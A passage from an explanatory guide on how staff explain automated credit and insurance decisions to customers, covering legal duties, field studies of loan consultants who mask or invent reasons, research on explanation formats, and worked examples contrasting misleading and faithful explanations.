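| US insurance based on a consumer report (FCRA) | The agency's name, any score used and its key factors, and the right to dispute data | With the adverse decision; oral notice is possible, but the score must be in writing or electronic | None, but the agency must investigate disputed data |
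| EU GDPR | How the procedure used the customer's data | Normally within a month of a request | For solely automated decisions |
| EU consumer credit | The refusal, any use of automated processing, and the right to a human assessment; an explanation on request | Refusal without delay | Whenever the credit check involves automated processing |
| EU AI Act | The use of a high-risk system; its role and the main elements of the decision on request | Main duties from December 2027 | Oversight by the organisation, no separate right to a review |
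| UK data protection | Information about the automated decision; the logic involved on request | Normally within a month of a request | For decisions without meaningful human involvement |

### When a person counts as the decision-maker

Under the GDPR and the UK Act, a customer's rights can depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision. In guidelines of 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that employers cannot avoid the rules just by putting an employee's name on every refusal. A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the system's result without any actual influence on it. A person's involvement counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the result and they consider all the relevant data.

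The UK Act uses a similar test, which is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. In its earlier guidance, the ICO distinguished between a person who weighs up the output before applying it and one who simply applies it. Simply applying the output doesn't count as meaningful involvement, nor does typing in the customer's details if the system then makes the decision alone.

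By these tests, an adviser who passes on a clear red light is not the decision-maker, regardless of how long the meeting lasted or who signed the letter, while a risk analyst who spends half a day on a yellow case almost certainly is. Cases between these two are harder to classify. An analyst who confirms 240 refusals in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which might be enough to notice a mistyped income but is hardly enough to consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic.

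An analyst who upholds 98 of 100 refusals may be deferring to the system, or the system may be right 98 times, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that the review is a formality. The bank would have a stronger case if it could show what the analyst looked at, how long the review took and why two decisions changed. Even then, under *SCHUFA*, a credit bureau's scoring can itself be an automated decision if the analyst draws strongly on the score, even though a person at the bank made the final decision.

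A later review can give the customer the human intervention they are entitled to by law, though it doesn't make the original refusal a human decision. The reviewer needs the power to change the result, which the adviser often lacks. If the nurse asks for a person to look at her case and the adviser only reads the screen to her again, she hasn't had a review. The adviser should send her request to someone who has the power to change the result.

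## What staff tell customers about decisions they did not make

Customers may have a legal right to the real reasons for a refusal, but what they hear depends on the employee who tells them. At a large German bank, some loan consultants blamed refusals on rules they had made up, although the system had given them a list of reasons. In *'Let Me Explain'* (2025), Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić compared the bank, which they studied between 2019 and 2025, with a seed company and a recruitment department, where staff also had to present AI decisions that they could not easily overrule.

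### Masking at a German bank

The bank's loan consultants, who do the same job as the loan advisers in earlier sections, used to decide many loans themselves. They could approve a borderline customer at a higher interest rate. When they refused a loan, they gave a reason the customer could understand, such as existing debts, and often added that the refusal was for the customer's own good.

In 2017 management handed loan decisions to an AI tool. The consultant now enters the customer's data, and the tool either approves the loan and sets the terms or refuses it. Consultants cannot change a refusal. They receive a page of bullet points with the reasons, but these only approximate how the model reached its decision, so even a consultant who reads them out word for word may leave something out.

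Consultants often found the page hard to believe or too vague to use. One could not understand why the tool refused someone with an above-average income and no debts, or what "unstable financial situation" meant.

Many consultants responded by keeping the screen turned away from the customer and explaining the refusal with reasons drawn from their own expertise, which Mayer and colleagues call masking. Masking need not be dishonest, because a consultant can hide the screen and still accurately explain the system's reasons in everyday language. But it misleads the customer if the consultant replaces those reasons with their own.

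When the page gave low income as the reason for a refusal but consultants could see that the customer earned more than average, they fell back on common causes of refusal, such as a new income threshold or a bad credit history. One consultant called it "quite convenient" to say that inflation or changes in the currency market had led to new thresholds, because the customer had no way of knowing. The consultant could then add that the threshold protected customers from taking on too much debt. The consultant had no evidence for the new threshold, its cause or its purpose.

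Besides any misreading of the page, the consultants had a motive to hide how little they now decided. Customers had always regarded them as the experts, and the consultants feared that anyone who found out would apply online instead. One said the bank's staff were becoming dependent on technology, but "you don't want to admit that to the customer". Training in how to read the list of reasons would do little for consultants who hide it because they fear looking redundant.

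### What customers made of the reasons

The researchers watched one consultant look at the screen and tell a customer that the bank had refused the loan because of a problem in his credit history. The customer was surprised and said he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted that there must be a negative entry he didn't know about, and the customer replied, "Mhm, okay, weird."

Mayer and colleagues do not report what was on the screen, so credit history may have been one of the listed reasons. Even so, when a customer objected, the consultant repeated the claim. A free copy of the customer's credit bureau data would have shown whether the entry existed.

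Few customers argued. One told the consultant, "I guess you know best." Another wondered aloud whether to try a competitor. A consultant could easily take either remark as acceptance, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a bank's explanations are true or even believable.

An invented reason can also lead the customer to fix the wrong problem. Imagine a customer who earns €3,400 a month and has overdrawn her account in four of the past six months. The model rejects her application because of the overdrafts, and the page gives the reason as "unstable financial situation". If the consultant invents an explanation and tells her that the income threshold has risen to €3,500, she may take on extra hours, apply again with the same overdrafts and be refused again. If the consultant instead reads her the phrase and admits not knowing what it refers to, she can at least ask the bank to find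 out.

Invented reasons can also hide the system's mistakes. If the page lists low income as the reason but the customer's payslip shows a good salary, someone may have typed the figure wrongly, and the consultant has reason to ask the underwriter or whoever else is responsible for the decision. A consultant who instead makes up an income threshold to explain the mismatch can leave such an error unnoticed, and may also put the bank in breach of its duty to explain.

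Mayer and colleagues observed confusion, doubt and talk of going elsewhere among customers. They did not follow customers beyond the branch, so they can't say how many acted on a false reason. By the researchers' last visit in 2025, the bank's managers had also begun to worry. One feared that customers would see no value in a branch if the technology did everything, and would go straight to a digital bank. The consultants had masked the system's output to prove that they were still useful, but their explanations may have convinced some customers that they were not.

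### How seed sorters learned to explain more

The seed company develops new plant varieties and has about 3,000 employees. Its seed sorters used to judge seeds by eye and by hand, and chose which of about 150 characteristics, such as colour and shape, to sort them by. Supply chain managers used the sorters' advice to decide which buyer should get which batch. Then the company introduced machines that scan each seed with X-rays and other imaging, assess its quality with a learned model and sort it immediately. Sorters cannot reverse the decision. They receive a graph and a report on the main features of the batch, and have to explain the result to the managers.

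At first the sorters masked the output, much as the loan consultants did. One said that sorters would mention colour or size "even if that was not the reason from the model". When a manager phoned to ask why the machine had rejected so many seeds, a sorter glanced at the graph and said it was probably discoloration. Later that week the manager complained at a team meeting that "colour" was not enough information to plan where to send a batch.

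The sorters began to study the machine's images and noticed small differences that might mean some seeds would come up late. They showed these to the managers and asked where each batch was going and what mattered to that buyer. These conversations became weekly meetings, and the sorters started small research projects comparing features in the images with how the seeds grew in the field. Mayer and colleagues call this enhancing, because the sorters added new knowledge of their own to the output.

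The researchers attribute the difference between the two workplaces mainly to repeated contact. A bank customer typically applies for a loan once, or a few times over several years. If the explanation is poor, the customer goes to another bank and the consultant never learns why. The sorters dealt with the same managers every week, and the managers had to act on what they heard, so they soon asked again if an answer was useless.

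This is convincing, but the sorters could also learn from the images, the seeds themselves and reports from buyers, while the consultants had only a page of bullet points. If every refused customer had complained, the consultants would have learned that their explanations were bad, but not the true reasons for the refusals. Feedback probably improves explanations only when staff can also find out more about the decision.

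The sorters' explanations were more useful than before, but they may not have given the model's actual reasons. A link between a pattern in an image and late growth does not show that the model rejected the seed because of it. Managers also used the explanations to dismiss buyers' complaints and refuse refunds. The study is about whether clients accepted a decision and the expert's authority, and it did not test whether the explanation was correct.

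### Recruiters who displayed the output

Recruiters at a consumer goods company did the opposite of masking. Senior managers had long doubted the recruiters' choice of candidates, believing they knew better who would succeed in the business. In 2018 an AI tool took over selecting candidates for interview, and recruiters could no longer see CVs or motivation letters. They put the tool's personality scores and word clouds into their briefings, hoping managers would find data harder to dismiss than a recruiter's opinion. Mayer and colleagues call this showcasing. One recruiter admitted to having "no clue" why the word cloud contained the traits it did.

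The managers were impressed at first, but soon wanted to know what the numbers meant. When a recruiter told one of them that a personality score of 59 was low, the manager asked why. In late 2019 the recruiters turned to calibrating, which means reworking the output until it seems to need no further explanation. They started a four-month project with the developers to design a clearer report, which described each score in words, compared candidates with high- and low-performing employees, and suggested interview questions about their weaker traits.

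Managers used the new report more than the old scores. One manager, undecided about a candidate who had divided opinion, cited her high AI score as an important reason to hire her. But the report looked more neutral than it was, because the recruiters had written the descriptions and chosen the comparison groups. A bank's neat printout comparing a refused applicant with "similar customers" could easily look more neutral than it is, too. The delivery driver's scorecard showed that changing the comparison group can change the main reason given, so the adviser would need to say which group the bank had used.

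| Practice | What staff do with the output | Who did it | How people responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hide it and give reasons from their own expertise | Loan consultants; seed sorters at first | Customers were puzzled; supply chain managers asked for detail |
| Showcasing | Present it as the main evidence | Recruiters at first | Managers were impressed, then asked what the scores meant |
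| Enhancing | Add their own knowledge and fit it to the listener's needs | Seed sorters later | Managers relied on the explanations and used them with buyers |
| Calibrating | Redesign it so that it seems to need no explanation | Recruiters later | Managers used it to choose questions and settle doubts |

### Experienced consultants and newcomers

Some bank employees were happy to show customers the screen. In *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) interviewed 39 loan consultants and 14 managers at a German bank in 2019, along with 11 people at the company that supplied its AI system. The bank had about 135,000 employees and had given loan decisions to AI in 2017. The bank in the later study matches both details, and Mayer worked on both studies, so this is almost certainly the same bank. The earlier study adds detail but should not count as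 independent confirmation.

Its subject was professional identity, or how people understand their work and themselves as members of a profession. Consultants who had decided loans before 2017 felt that the system had demoted them. One compared the old job to being a mayor or a pastor, someone people could always go to for advice, while another now felt like a "data entry assistant". Newer consultants, many of whom had come from the service desk, could do the job only because the system made the decisions, and they were pleased to have it.

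The newcomers had no reputation as decision-makers to protect, so they could be open about not having made the decision. One liked being able to show the customer the refusal because it ended the discussion. The newcomers followed the guide that the system produced for each conversation, and could ask the supplier questions by live chat without revealing to colleagues that they didn't know the answer. But they could get stuck when a customer wanted more than the guide contained. One admitted that they sometimes couldn't explain a refusal convincingly.

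Experienced consultants claimed to handle customers' questions about these decisions better than newcomers did. They also steered conversations towards savings plans and other products where their advice still counted. But they knew no more about the model than newcomers, because the supplier explained how it worked to only a few of its own staff and to nobody at the bank. Experience helped them find a plausible reason for a refusal, but they could not tell whether it was the correct one.

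Some of them did discover a real rule by trial and error. The system refused people who had lived in Germany for less than six months, according to the researchers, or less than a year, according to one consultant. A consultant who knew this could have told customers the actual reason and when to apply again. Instead, some entered a longer stay and reran the application to get it approved. One suggested doing this for customers who seemed "nice", so the rule would apply only to customers the consultant didn't like. The supplier could see these changes and tolerated some of them, but stepped in when it found a cluster of them at one branch.

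### Answering for a decision without the power to change it

Bank staff in the United States described a similar position, though none of those quoted said they had invented reasons. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. The five finance workers, two of them branch managers, entered applications into automated underwriting systems and told customers the results. One said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

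Lee and colleagues describe this as a gap between authority (issuing a decision) and accountability (having to justify it, explain it or deal with the consequences). A radiologist in the study had both, because the AI pointed out possible findings and the radiologist made the final decision. The bankers, however, had to account for decisions the system had made.

The staff lacked information as well as power. One loan officer said it was hard to teach clients anything when the system gave answers such as "no" and "refer with caution". When a customer referred a friend in a very similar situation, the system approved one of them and refused the other, and the loan officer could only say, "I don't know man, I'm sorry." That answer is better than a made-up income threshold because it is true, but it leaves the customer with no next step.

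In other cases, even a clear explanation would have left the two branch managers defending decisions they believed were wrong. They described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the decisions failed to reflect those circumstances, but they had few ways to record an exception in the system or change the result.

In *The AI-DEC*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2024) had asked the same 16 workers to design the explanations they wanted, using cards that offered different kinds of content and ways to present it. All five finance workers wanted help planning the next step. The loan officer designed a test function that would show what happened if one detail changed, such as the loan size. The loan officer also wanted to see the customer's credit score and debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes on debt payments), alongside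 ways to save and other loans to consider. The youngest banker was uncomfortable repeatedly asking a manager and wanted examples of what experienced colleagues had done in similar cases.

These requests make sense, but a familiar figure may not be the reason for the decision. If a customer's debt-to-income ratio is high but the system refused the loan because of late payments, displaying the ratio will make the wrong explanation more convincing. The test function is safer because it shows how the system responds to a change, but it would also help anyone who wanted to alter entries until the system approved the loan, as some of the German consultants did.

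The 2026 study cannot show that the gap in authority caused these needs. Each kind of AI role it covered came mainly from one industry, so the bankers and doctors may have wanted different explanations just because their work differs. Lee and colleagues also interviewed no customers, so they know what bankers thought customers needed but not what customers would have found helpful.

### How common invented reasons are

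Nobody knows how often bank staff invent reasons. Mayer and colleagues interviewed 55 consultants but do not report how many masked the output or how often their explanations contradicted the page. They interviewed only 15 customers and observed work at the bank for about 31 days, compared with about 170 at the seed company and 180 with the recruiters. The best-documented false explanations in lending therefore come from one bank, which was also the workplace the researchers observed least. The American interviews don't show how common invented reasons are either, because five people who say they didn't know what to tell customers may not be typical, and may not mention the times they made something up.

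The comparison between workplaces has a similar weakness. The three researchers began separate projects and only later noticed the common theme. They explain the results by whether clients valued the experts' knowledge and whether the two sides met often. But banks, seed companies and recruitment departments differ in many other ways, and three cases are too few to rule those out as explanations.

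Evidence from a very different job suggests that staff also improvise for reasons other than professional pride. Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, interviewed 16 drivers for a South Korean ride-pooling service in which software chooses the route and the order of stops. When passengers asked why the route had changed, drivers had little training or information to help them answer. Some said that another passenger had joined, which the drivers could see for themselves. One said that the system had set the most efficient route overall, which a driver could hardly verify. Drivers found it difficult to say nothing, because passengers might blame them for the detour and passengers' ratings counted towards their evaluation. Bank consultants might likewise improvise to get through an awkward conversation, even if they no longer feared looking redundant.

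Few studies examine what benefits caseworkers say to people about automated decisions. The Robodebt inquiry heard only a second-hand account of what staff had told one woman about her debt. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* comes closer by analysing how letters from Sweden's public employment service explain AI-based decisions about support for jobseekers, but letters don't show how caseworkers answer jobseekers' questions. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (2024) found that the agency's neural network was opaque and that its managers lacked a full technical understanding of it. Caseworkers were therefore unlikely to get a better explanation from their managers.

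Swedish caseworkers also have more authority than the German loan consultants. Fredriksson and Rambjer report in *Prediction versus discretion* that the caseworkers see the tool's recommendation and then make the final decision on who joins a support programme, so their own reasons can be part of a true explanation. One difficulty with this arrangement, according to Næsborg-Andersen, Hammerslev and Ullits in *Decision-supporting algorithms in the public sector*, is that caseworkers must be able to explain their reasoning but increasingly rely on algorithms that prioritise the result over the reasoning behind it.

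Software can make it hard for staff to explain a decision accurately even when they made it themselves. Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsman, in *The Swedish Public Employment Service is criticised for shortcomings in the design*, examined decisions to remove jobseekers from the agency's register. Case officers had to choose one of eight preset reasons and could add to it in a text box, but could not write the whole justification themselves. An officer whose real reason was not among the eight had to start from one that didn't fit. The Ombudsman warned that such a system risks producing misleading or inaccurate reasons.

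Comparable studies of insurance agents and claims handlers are even harder to find. If repeated contact does improve explanations, agents who see the same customers at every renewal should explain decisions better than claims handlers who deal with someone once after an accident. But even an agent who hears the same complaint about prices every year needs someone at the insurer who can explain why prices rose.

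## How to explain a decision to a customer

After a refusal, a customer can correct a mistake, ask for a review, change something and apply again, or try another company. An explanation should help them choose. It also has to be faithful, meaning that it names the factors that in fact produced the decision. Staff can usually give the information in this order:

1. The outcome, in plain words and before anything else.
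2. The part the system played, and whether a person also considered the case.
3. The main reasons, and which way each one counted if the employee knows.
4. The data behind those reasons and where it came from.
5. What would have changed the result.
6. How to correct the data or ask for a review.

An insurance agent explaining a premium can use the same list, starting with the new price and how far it has risen.

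Staff can easily leave out that the decision was automated, because "we've looked at your application" sounds friendlier than "our system refused it". But customers assume a person made the decision unless told otherwise, according to one of the studies summarised by Rotterdam School of Management (2022).

Staff may also want to replace an awkward reason with a kinder one. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a lender free to do this could give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic, such as race. The customer cannot tell whether the reason was changed out of kindness or to deceive them.

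### What people want to know

The order is a matter of judgement, but research on what people ask for supports most of the list. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, showed 397 people recruited online a case in which a lender had refused someone a home loan. One group learned only that the company had said no. A second group also saw the factors an automated system had used, a third saw those factors ranked by importance as well, and a fourth also saw three changes, any one of which would have led to approval. An explanation of what would have changed the outcome is called a counterfactual explanation.

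| What people saw | Felt they lacked information | Rated the information adequate (1–5) | Rated the process trustworthy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 79% | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Factors added | 46% | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Ranking added | 37% | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Possible changes added | 22% | 3.68 | 3.51 |

The bare list of factors did not significantly improve either rating. It left people with new questions, such as whether being married had helped or hurt the applicant. Some people saw gender on the list and assumed the lender was using it against women, although it was the least important factor. An employee who reads out a list of factors should therefore be ready to explain how each one affected the decision, or to find out.

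The possible changes helped most, but about a fifth of the comments on them questioned whether some of them would do any good, since moving to a different area, for example, doesn't make anyone better able to repay. The ratings also show only how people felt about someone else's refusal. Schoeffer and colleagues did not test whether the system deserved the extra trust.

People don't always know what to ask. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, interviewed 24 people who had to vote on whether to adopt either a system for predicting jobseekers' chances of work or a health wristband for older people. The participants included jobseekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. They asked 51 questions about errors, limits and reliability, and 18 about why anyone wanted the system. One jobseeker asked whether there was a right of appeal. But participants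 asked most of their questions about the data only after the researchers gave them a list of possible questions. A customer who has just been refused will find it harder to think of such questions, so staff should bring up the data and the review without being asked.

### The driver's refusal, explained badly and well

The delivery driver scored 120 points on a scorecard with a cut-off of 130. Suppose he owes $4,000 on a credit card with a $5,000 limit, and the scorecard gives 25 points to people who use more than half of their limit and 35 to people who use a little less than half.

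In the poor version, the customer asks why the lender turned him down. The employee answers, "Computer says no, I'm afraid. It's probably your irregular hours. They don't like that at the moment." When the customer asks whether he can do anything about it, the employee says, "Pay your card down a bit and try again in three months. You should be fine."

The scorecard has no factor for irregular hours, so the employee made up that reason. The advice about the card concerns a real factor, but paying the balance down "a bit", to $3,000, would leave the customer above half of his limit and earn him no extra points. He also leaves without knowing what data the lender used or that he can dispute it.

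In a good explanation, the employee starts with the result: "We've refused your application. Our scoring system made that decision. I can't change it, but I can send your application to an underwriter if there's something the system didn't have." The customer, a driver, asks if it was his irregular hours. "No, the system doesn't use your hours. You got 120 points and needed 130. Compared with other applicants, you lost the most points on how long you've been in your job and how much of your card limit you're using. Your form says you've been there eight months, and the credit bureau's records show you owe $4,000 on a $5,000 limit. Is that right?"

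He says it is, except that he paid off $1,000 last week. "The bureau may not have that payment yet, but it wouldn't have been enough. If you'd owed less than $2,500 and everything else had been the same, you'd have had ten more points and just passed." He asks whether he will get the loan if he pays off enough to get below $2,500. "I can't promise that. We'd score you again on your situation that day, and our rules might have changed. The letter will tell you how to get a free copy of your credit report and dispute anything that's wrong. Is there anything about your money that the form didn't ask?"

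This explanation takes about two minutes longer. If the lender keeps its points and cut-off confidential, the employee can leave them out and still tell the customer that a balance below $2,500 would have been enough on this application.

### Why ten more points are no promise

The ten points describe the application the driver has already made. His next one may differ in other ways. If he pays down the card but also moves to a better-paid job, he could lose ten of his points for length of employment:

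At the refusal: 20 (employment) + 25 (card use) + 30 (address) + 45 (debts) = 120

With lower card use: 20 + 35 + 30 + 45 = 130

With lower card use and a new job: 10 + 35 + 30 + 45 = 120

He would have done what the employee suggested and still be ten points short. Borrowing elsewhere to pay off the card could also leave him short by lowering his points for existing debts. The lender could also raise its cut-off, or refuse him on a rule unrelated to the score.

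On a scorecard, card use earns the same ten points whatever else is true of the customer, but in a learned model the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old who has $4,000 in her account and learns that $14,000 would have got her the loan. She plans to save the difference over two years, but by then she will be 34, and the model may have different requirements for a 34-year-old. In a sufficiently complicated model, even saving more than the suggested amount could lead to a refusal.

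Günther and colleagues propose that lenders state these conditions along with the suggestion. In their example, built from German credit data, an applicant is told that savings of 100 marks would lead to approval. The applicant is also told that more savings would do no harm, that opening a current account would invalidate the advice, and that changing jobs or having more or fewer dependants might. An adviser can't work out these conditions at the counter, so whoever runs the model has to supply them.

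Suggestions can also go wrong when someone treats the most important reason for a decision as the best thing to change. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter written by a language model for an applicant with an estimated risk of 70%, where the limit was 25%. The letter names the 48-month loan term as the main reason and recommends a term closer to 18 months as the most effective step. It is clear and well organised, but it doesn't show that 18 months would bring the risk below 25%. A shorter term also means higher monthly payments. Without interest, a €4,800 loan costs €100 a month over 48 months and €267 a month over 18.

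Customers know better than the lender which changes they can make. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), a study with 41 participants, one participant ruled out raising their income by more than 20% because it would mean changing jobs. Another refused any suggestion that needed a credit score above 780, which would take years of on-time payments. If any one of several changes would have led to a different decision, the employee can offer two and ask the customer which is realistic.

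Telling customers what a reason does not show also helps. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, gave nine people explanations of a decision on a credit card limit and asked questions that the explanations could not answer. Participants often filled the gap with an assumption without noticing. More explanations alone did not reliably correct these assumptions. In a second study with 316 people, a chatbot did better by pointing out what the first explanation could not support and then giving one that answered the question. An employee can do the same by saying, "This tells you what counted against you, but not how much you'd need to change it. I'll ask."

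### Helping customers spot mistakes

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, has tested whether explanations help people recognise a wrong decision. Its research note *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 8,860 UK adults recruited online. Each person saw five invented credit applications, each with the applicant's true details, the decision and an explanation, and either accepted or challenged each decision. Participants earned money for correct answers.

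Two of the five decisions were right. In the third, the system had recorded a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In the fourth, the data was correct, but the system had considered only debt collection and left out the applicant's £180,000 income and low use of credit. In the fifth, it had left out an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four explanations. The data-centred one listed all the information available to the system, including items it had not used, along with its sources and the averages for past applicants. The factor-centred one listed only the factors the system had used, with the importance and direction of each. The third combined parts of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule to that combination.

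| Explanation | Spotted wrong data | Spotted reliance on one factor | Spotted the ignored income | Correct across all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centred | 92% | 77% | 51% | 82% |
| Factor-centred | 94% | 71% | 40% | 79% |
| Combined | 95% | 71% | 36% | 78% |
| Combined, with the rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 75% |

The data-centred explanation was by far the best for challenging faulty logic. It was about two percentage points worse for spotting wrong data, perhaps because people had more entries to read, but more than 90% of every group found that error. Showing people the decision rule was the most harmful. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people checked whether the system had followed the rule and stopped asking whether the rule was sensible. They still felt more confident than the data-centred group that they could challenge a wrong decision.

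Over 90% of every group accepted the two correct decisions, so the data-centred group was not simply more suspicious. But every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much any of the explanations helped. Three of the five decisions were wrong, a far higher share than a customer should expect, and participants knew that the system could make errors. The researchers also judged whether the system's logic was faulty by comparing it with their own simplified predictions, but a real lender might deliberately refuse someone with a recent debt collection account, whatever their income.

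The results give staff a reason to ask customers two separate questions. Asking "Is any of this wrong?" should bring up errors such as a mistyped income or somebody else's debt. Asking "Is there anything important that isn't here?" lets the customer mention what the system ignored, which the list of reasons can't show. EU guidelines quoted in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) would add an explanation of why the company considers each category of data relevant.

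The experiment also supports telling customers plainly what the system does. Fewer than half of each group correctly identified its role, which was to compare applicants with similar people and flag risky ones for a person to review.

### When the employee doesn't know the reason

An employee who sees only "unstable financial situation" as the reason for a decision can still tell the customer the outcome, how to ask for a review and, usually, who or what made the decision. If the customer asks what the reason means, the employee can say: "The system gives 'unstable financial situation' as the reason. I don't know what it's referring to, and I'd rather not guess. I'll ask the credit team and ring you by Thursday." In the United States, a guess could count as the lender's legal statement of reasons.

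The employee can also tell the customer what the check is for. INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them* describes a field experiment with an online shopping platform that had declined 16,399 purchases. The company's usual message told customers only that it had blocked the purchase because of "customer-related issues". For every seventh purchase, the researchers added that the company did this to protect customers' financial well-being. Everyone who received the usual message contacted customer support. Customers who also received the added sentence were 7.4% less likely to do so, and the company resolved their enquiries nearly two hours faster.

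Fewer complaints don't prove that an explanation is better. The added sentence didn't tell customers why their own purchases had failed. The algorithm checked whether buyers had enough money in their accounts, which presumably protected the company as well as the customer. In another of the experiments, people preferred even an openly unfair explanation to none. Explaining an algorithm's purpose can therefore calm a customer who has good grounds to complain, so staff should do this only if they also promise to find out the actual reason for the decision.

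People who could retry a task were more likely to do so, and more satisfied, when they were told what they had done wrong than when they were told a general purpose. Borrowers who can apply again are in a similar position. The least popular wording was "a complicated black-box algorithm which cannot be explained". An employee who says that nobody understands the system is probably repeating hearsay from colleagues, and gives the customer no reason to expect an answer.

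### When the employee disagrees

A manager's disagreement with the system helps the customer only if it rests on something an underwriter can check. One of the US branch managers who thought the system treated disaster victims too harshly might say: "The system counts your bankruptcy, whatever caused it. I think the flood matters, so I'm sending the underwriter your insurance papers. The answer may still be no." This lets the customer distinguish the reason for the system's decision, the manager's own view and the limits of the manager's power.

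Defending a refusal with arguments the employee doesn't believe would mislead the customer about how much support the decision has. Criticizing the system ("it does this to everyone") can also mislead them, by suggesting that the result is a mistake when it may be the bank's policy. If the employee disagrees only because the customer seems reliable, it is better to keep that opinion private and explain how to request a review. If the employer doesn't allow referrals, the employee can report the problem internally and tell the customer how to complain.

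### Whether customers mind who decided

Staff may hide the system's part in a decision because they expect customers to resent it. When the Rotterdam researchers asked managers, most also expected customers to react worse to a refusal from an algorithm than to one from a person, but about the same to an acceptance from either, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*.

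Across ten studies on loans, memberships and other applications, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, in *Thumbs Up or Down*, found that people thought less well of a company when an algorithm accepted them than when an employee did. The difference was smaller for refusals. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that customers protect their self-worth by blaming whoever or whatever turned them down. When a person accepts them, they can feel that they earned it, but being accepted by an algorithm makes them feel like a number.

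A bank therefore gains little goodwill by pretending that a person refused the loan. It also gains little by saying that someone monitors the algorithm. Telling customers this did not make them happier about being accepted by an algorithm, but giving it a human name or face did. Rotterdam School of Management recommends that managers humanise algorithms in this way, but it is a poor idea for refusals, because a customer who thinks "Anna" considered the case may not realise that they could ask for a person to look at it.

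Customers may still prefer human decisions in general. In *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?*, Xu and Qi found that customers usually considered loan officers more humane and trustworthy than algorithms, but accepted an algorithm more readily when they could understand how it reached its decision. This gives staff another reason to explain the system instead of hiding it.

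### When a human voice makes a wrong result more convincing

A banker's involvement can make people more willing to follow an AI model's advice, even if it doesn't improve the advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this at one of Germany's largest savings banks. They trained an AI model on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. Then 27 of the bank's advisers assessed loans before and after seeing the model's risk rating, and gave their own recommendations on whether to invest. The advisers changed some of the model's advice, but their recommendations were about as accurate as the model's.

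The researchers then approached customers visiting two branches and analysed the choices of 130 of them. Each customer had €100 to invest in each of ten real personal loans, and decided once before receiving advice and once after. The researchers randomly assigned customers to be told that the advice came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. The third group received the same advice as the second but was not told about the AI.

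Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, after adjusting for differences in the recommendations the two groups received. On the four loans where both groups received identical advice, 79% of final decisions matched it with a banker involved and 68% without. The effect was clear for riskier loans, at 21 points, but for safer loans it was too small to be sure of.

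Hiding the AI made no significant difference to the effect, which suggests that the reason customers followed the banker was not that two advisers seemed better than one. A follow-up online experiment gave the same stated accuracy for both sources. Its analysis of 87 people also pointed to emotional trust in the adviser rather than a belief that the advice was more accurate.

In the branches, this trust helped customers. Seven of the ten recommendations were right, and customers who heard from a banker working with the AI earned about 45% more than those who heard from the AI alone. But Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could hurt customers if the AI were unreliable, because the banker would make bad advice more credible.

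The study concerned investments, where customers were free to ignore the advice they heard. After a refusal, the comparable choice is whether to accept the result or challenge it. If the 11-point gap on identical advice carried over, then of every 100 customers wrongly refused, 11 more would not ask for a review because an adviser had told them the result in person. Nobody has measured this. The effect depends largely on what the adviser says, and an adviser who tells customers that they can ask for a review could just as well have the opposite effect.

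Customers may also ask staff to judge the system or its decision for them. One jobseeker in the interviews by Schmude and colleagues began by asking the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" A refused borrower might ask the adviser whether the decision is fair. "Yes, I'm sure it's right" would reassure the borrower, but an adviser who has seen only the system's result can't know that. The adviser can instead separate what they have checked from what they haven't: "I've compared your income with your payslips, and it's correct. I haven't seen how the system worked out the rest, so I can't tell you whether it got that right, but an underwriter can."

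## Giving customers, staff and underwriters the same account

A refused customer may read a letter, phone the call centre and then ask an underwriter for a review. Each step can involve different software with its own method for selecting reasons. The customer may therefore get several different main reasons for one decision, even if every calculation is correct.

### How one refusal gets four explanations

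The delivery driver scored 120 points, ten short of the cut-off. Suppose the lender bought its letter software, call-centre screen and underwriting system at different times. The letter compares the driver with people who scored just above the cut-off, and the screen compares him with all applicants. The underwriter's file compares his points on each factor with the maximum: 45 for length of employment, 55 for card use, 40 for time at address and 80 for existing debts.

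| Source | Comparison | First reason | Second reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | People just above the cut-off | Length of employment (18 points short) | Card use (5 short) |
| Employee's screen | All applicants | Card use (25 short) | Length of employment (15 short) |
| Underwriter's file | Highest possible points | Existing debts (35 short) | Card use (30 short) |
| Employee's guess | None | Irregular hours | None |

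The driver reads the letter and phones to ask about his job. The employee tells him the main problem is his card, then adds that his irregular hours can't have helped. When he asks for a review, the underwriter sees existing debts at the top of the file and requests his loan statements. The driver has now been given four reasons and may well suspect that the lender is making them up, although only the remark about his hours was a guess. Training might have prevented that guess but not the other differences, because the other three reasons were read correctly from different lists.

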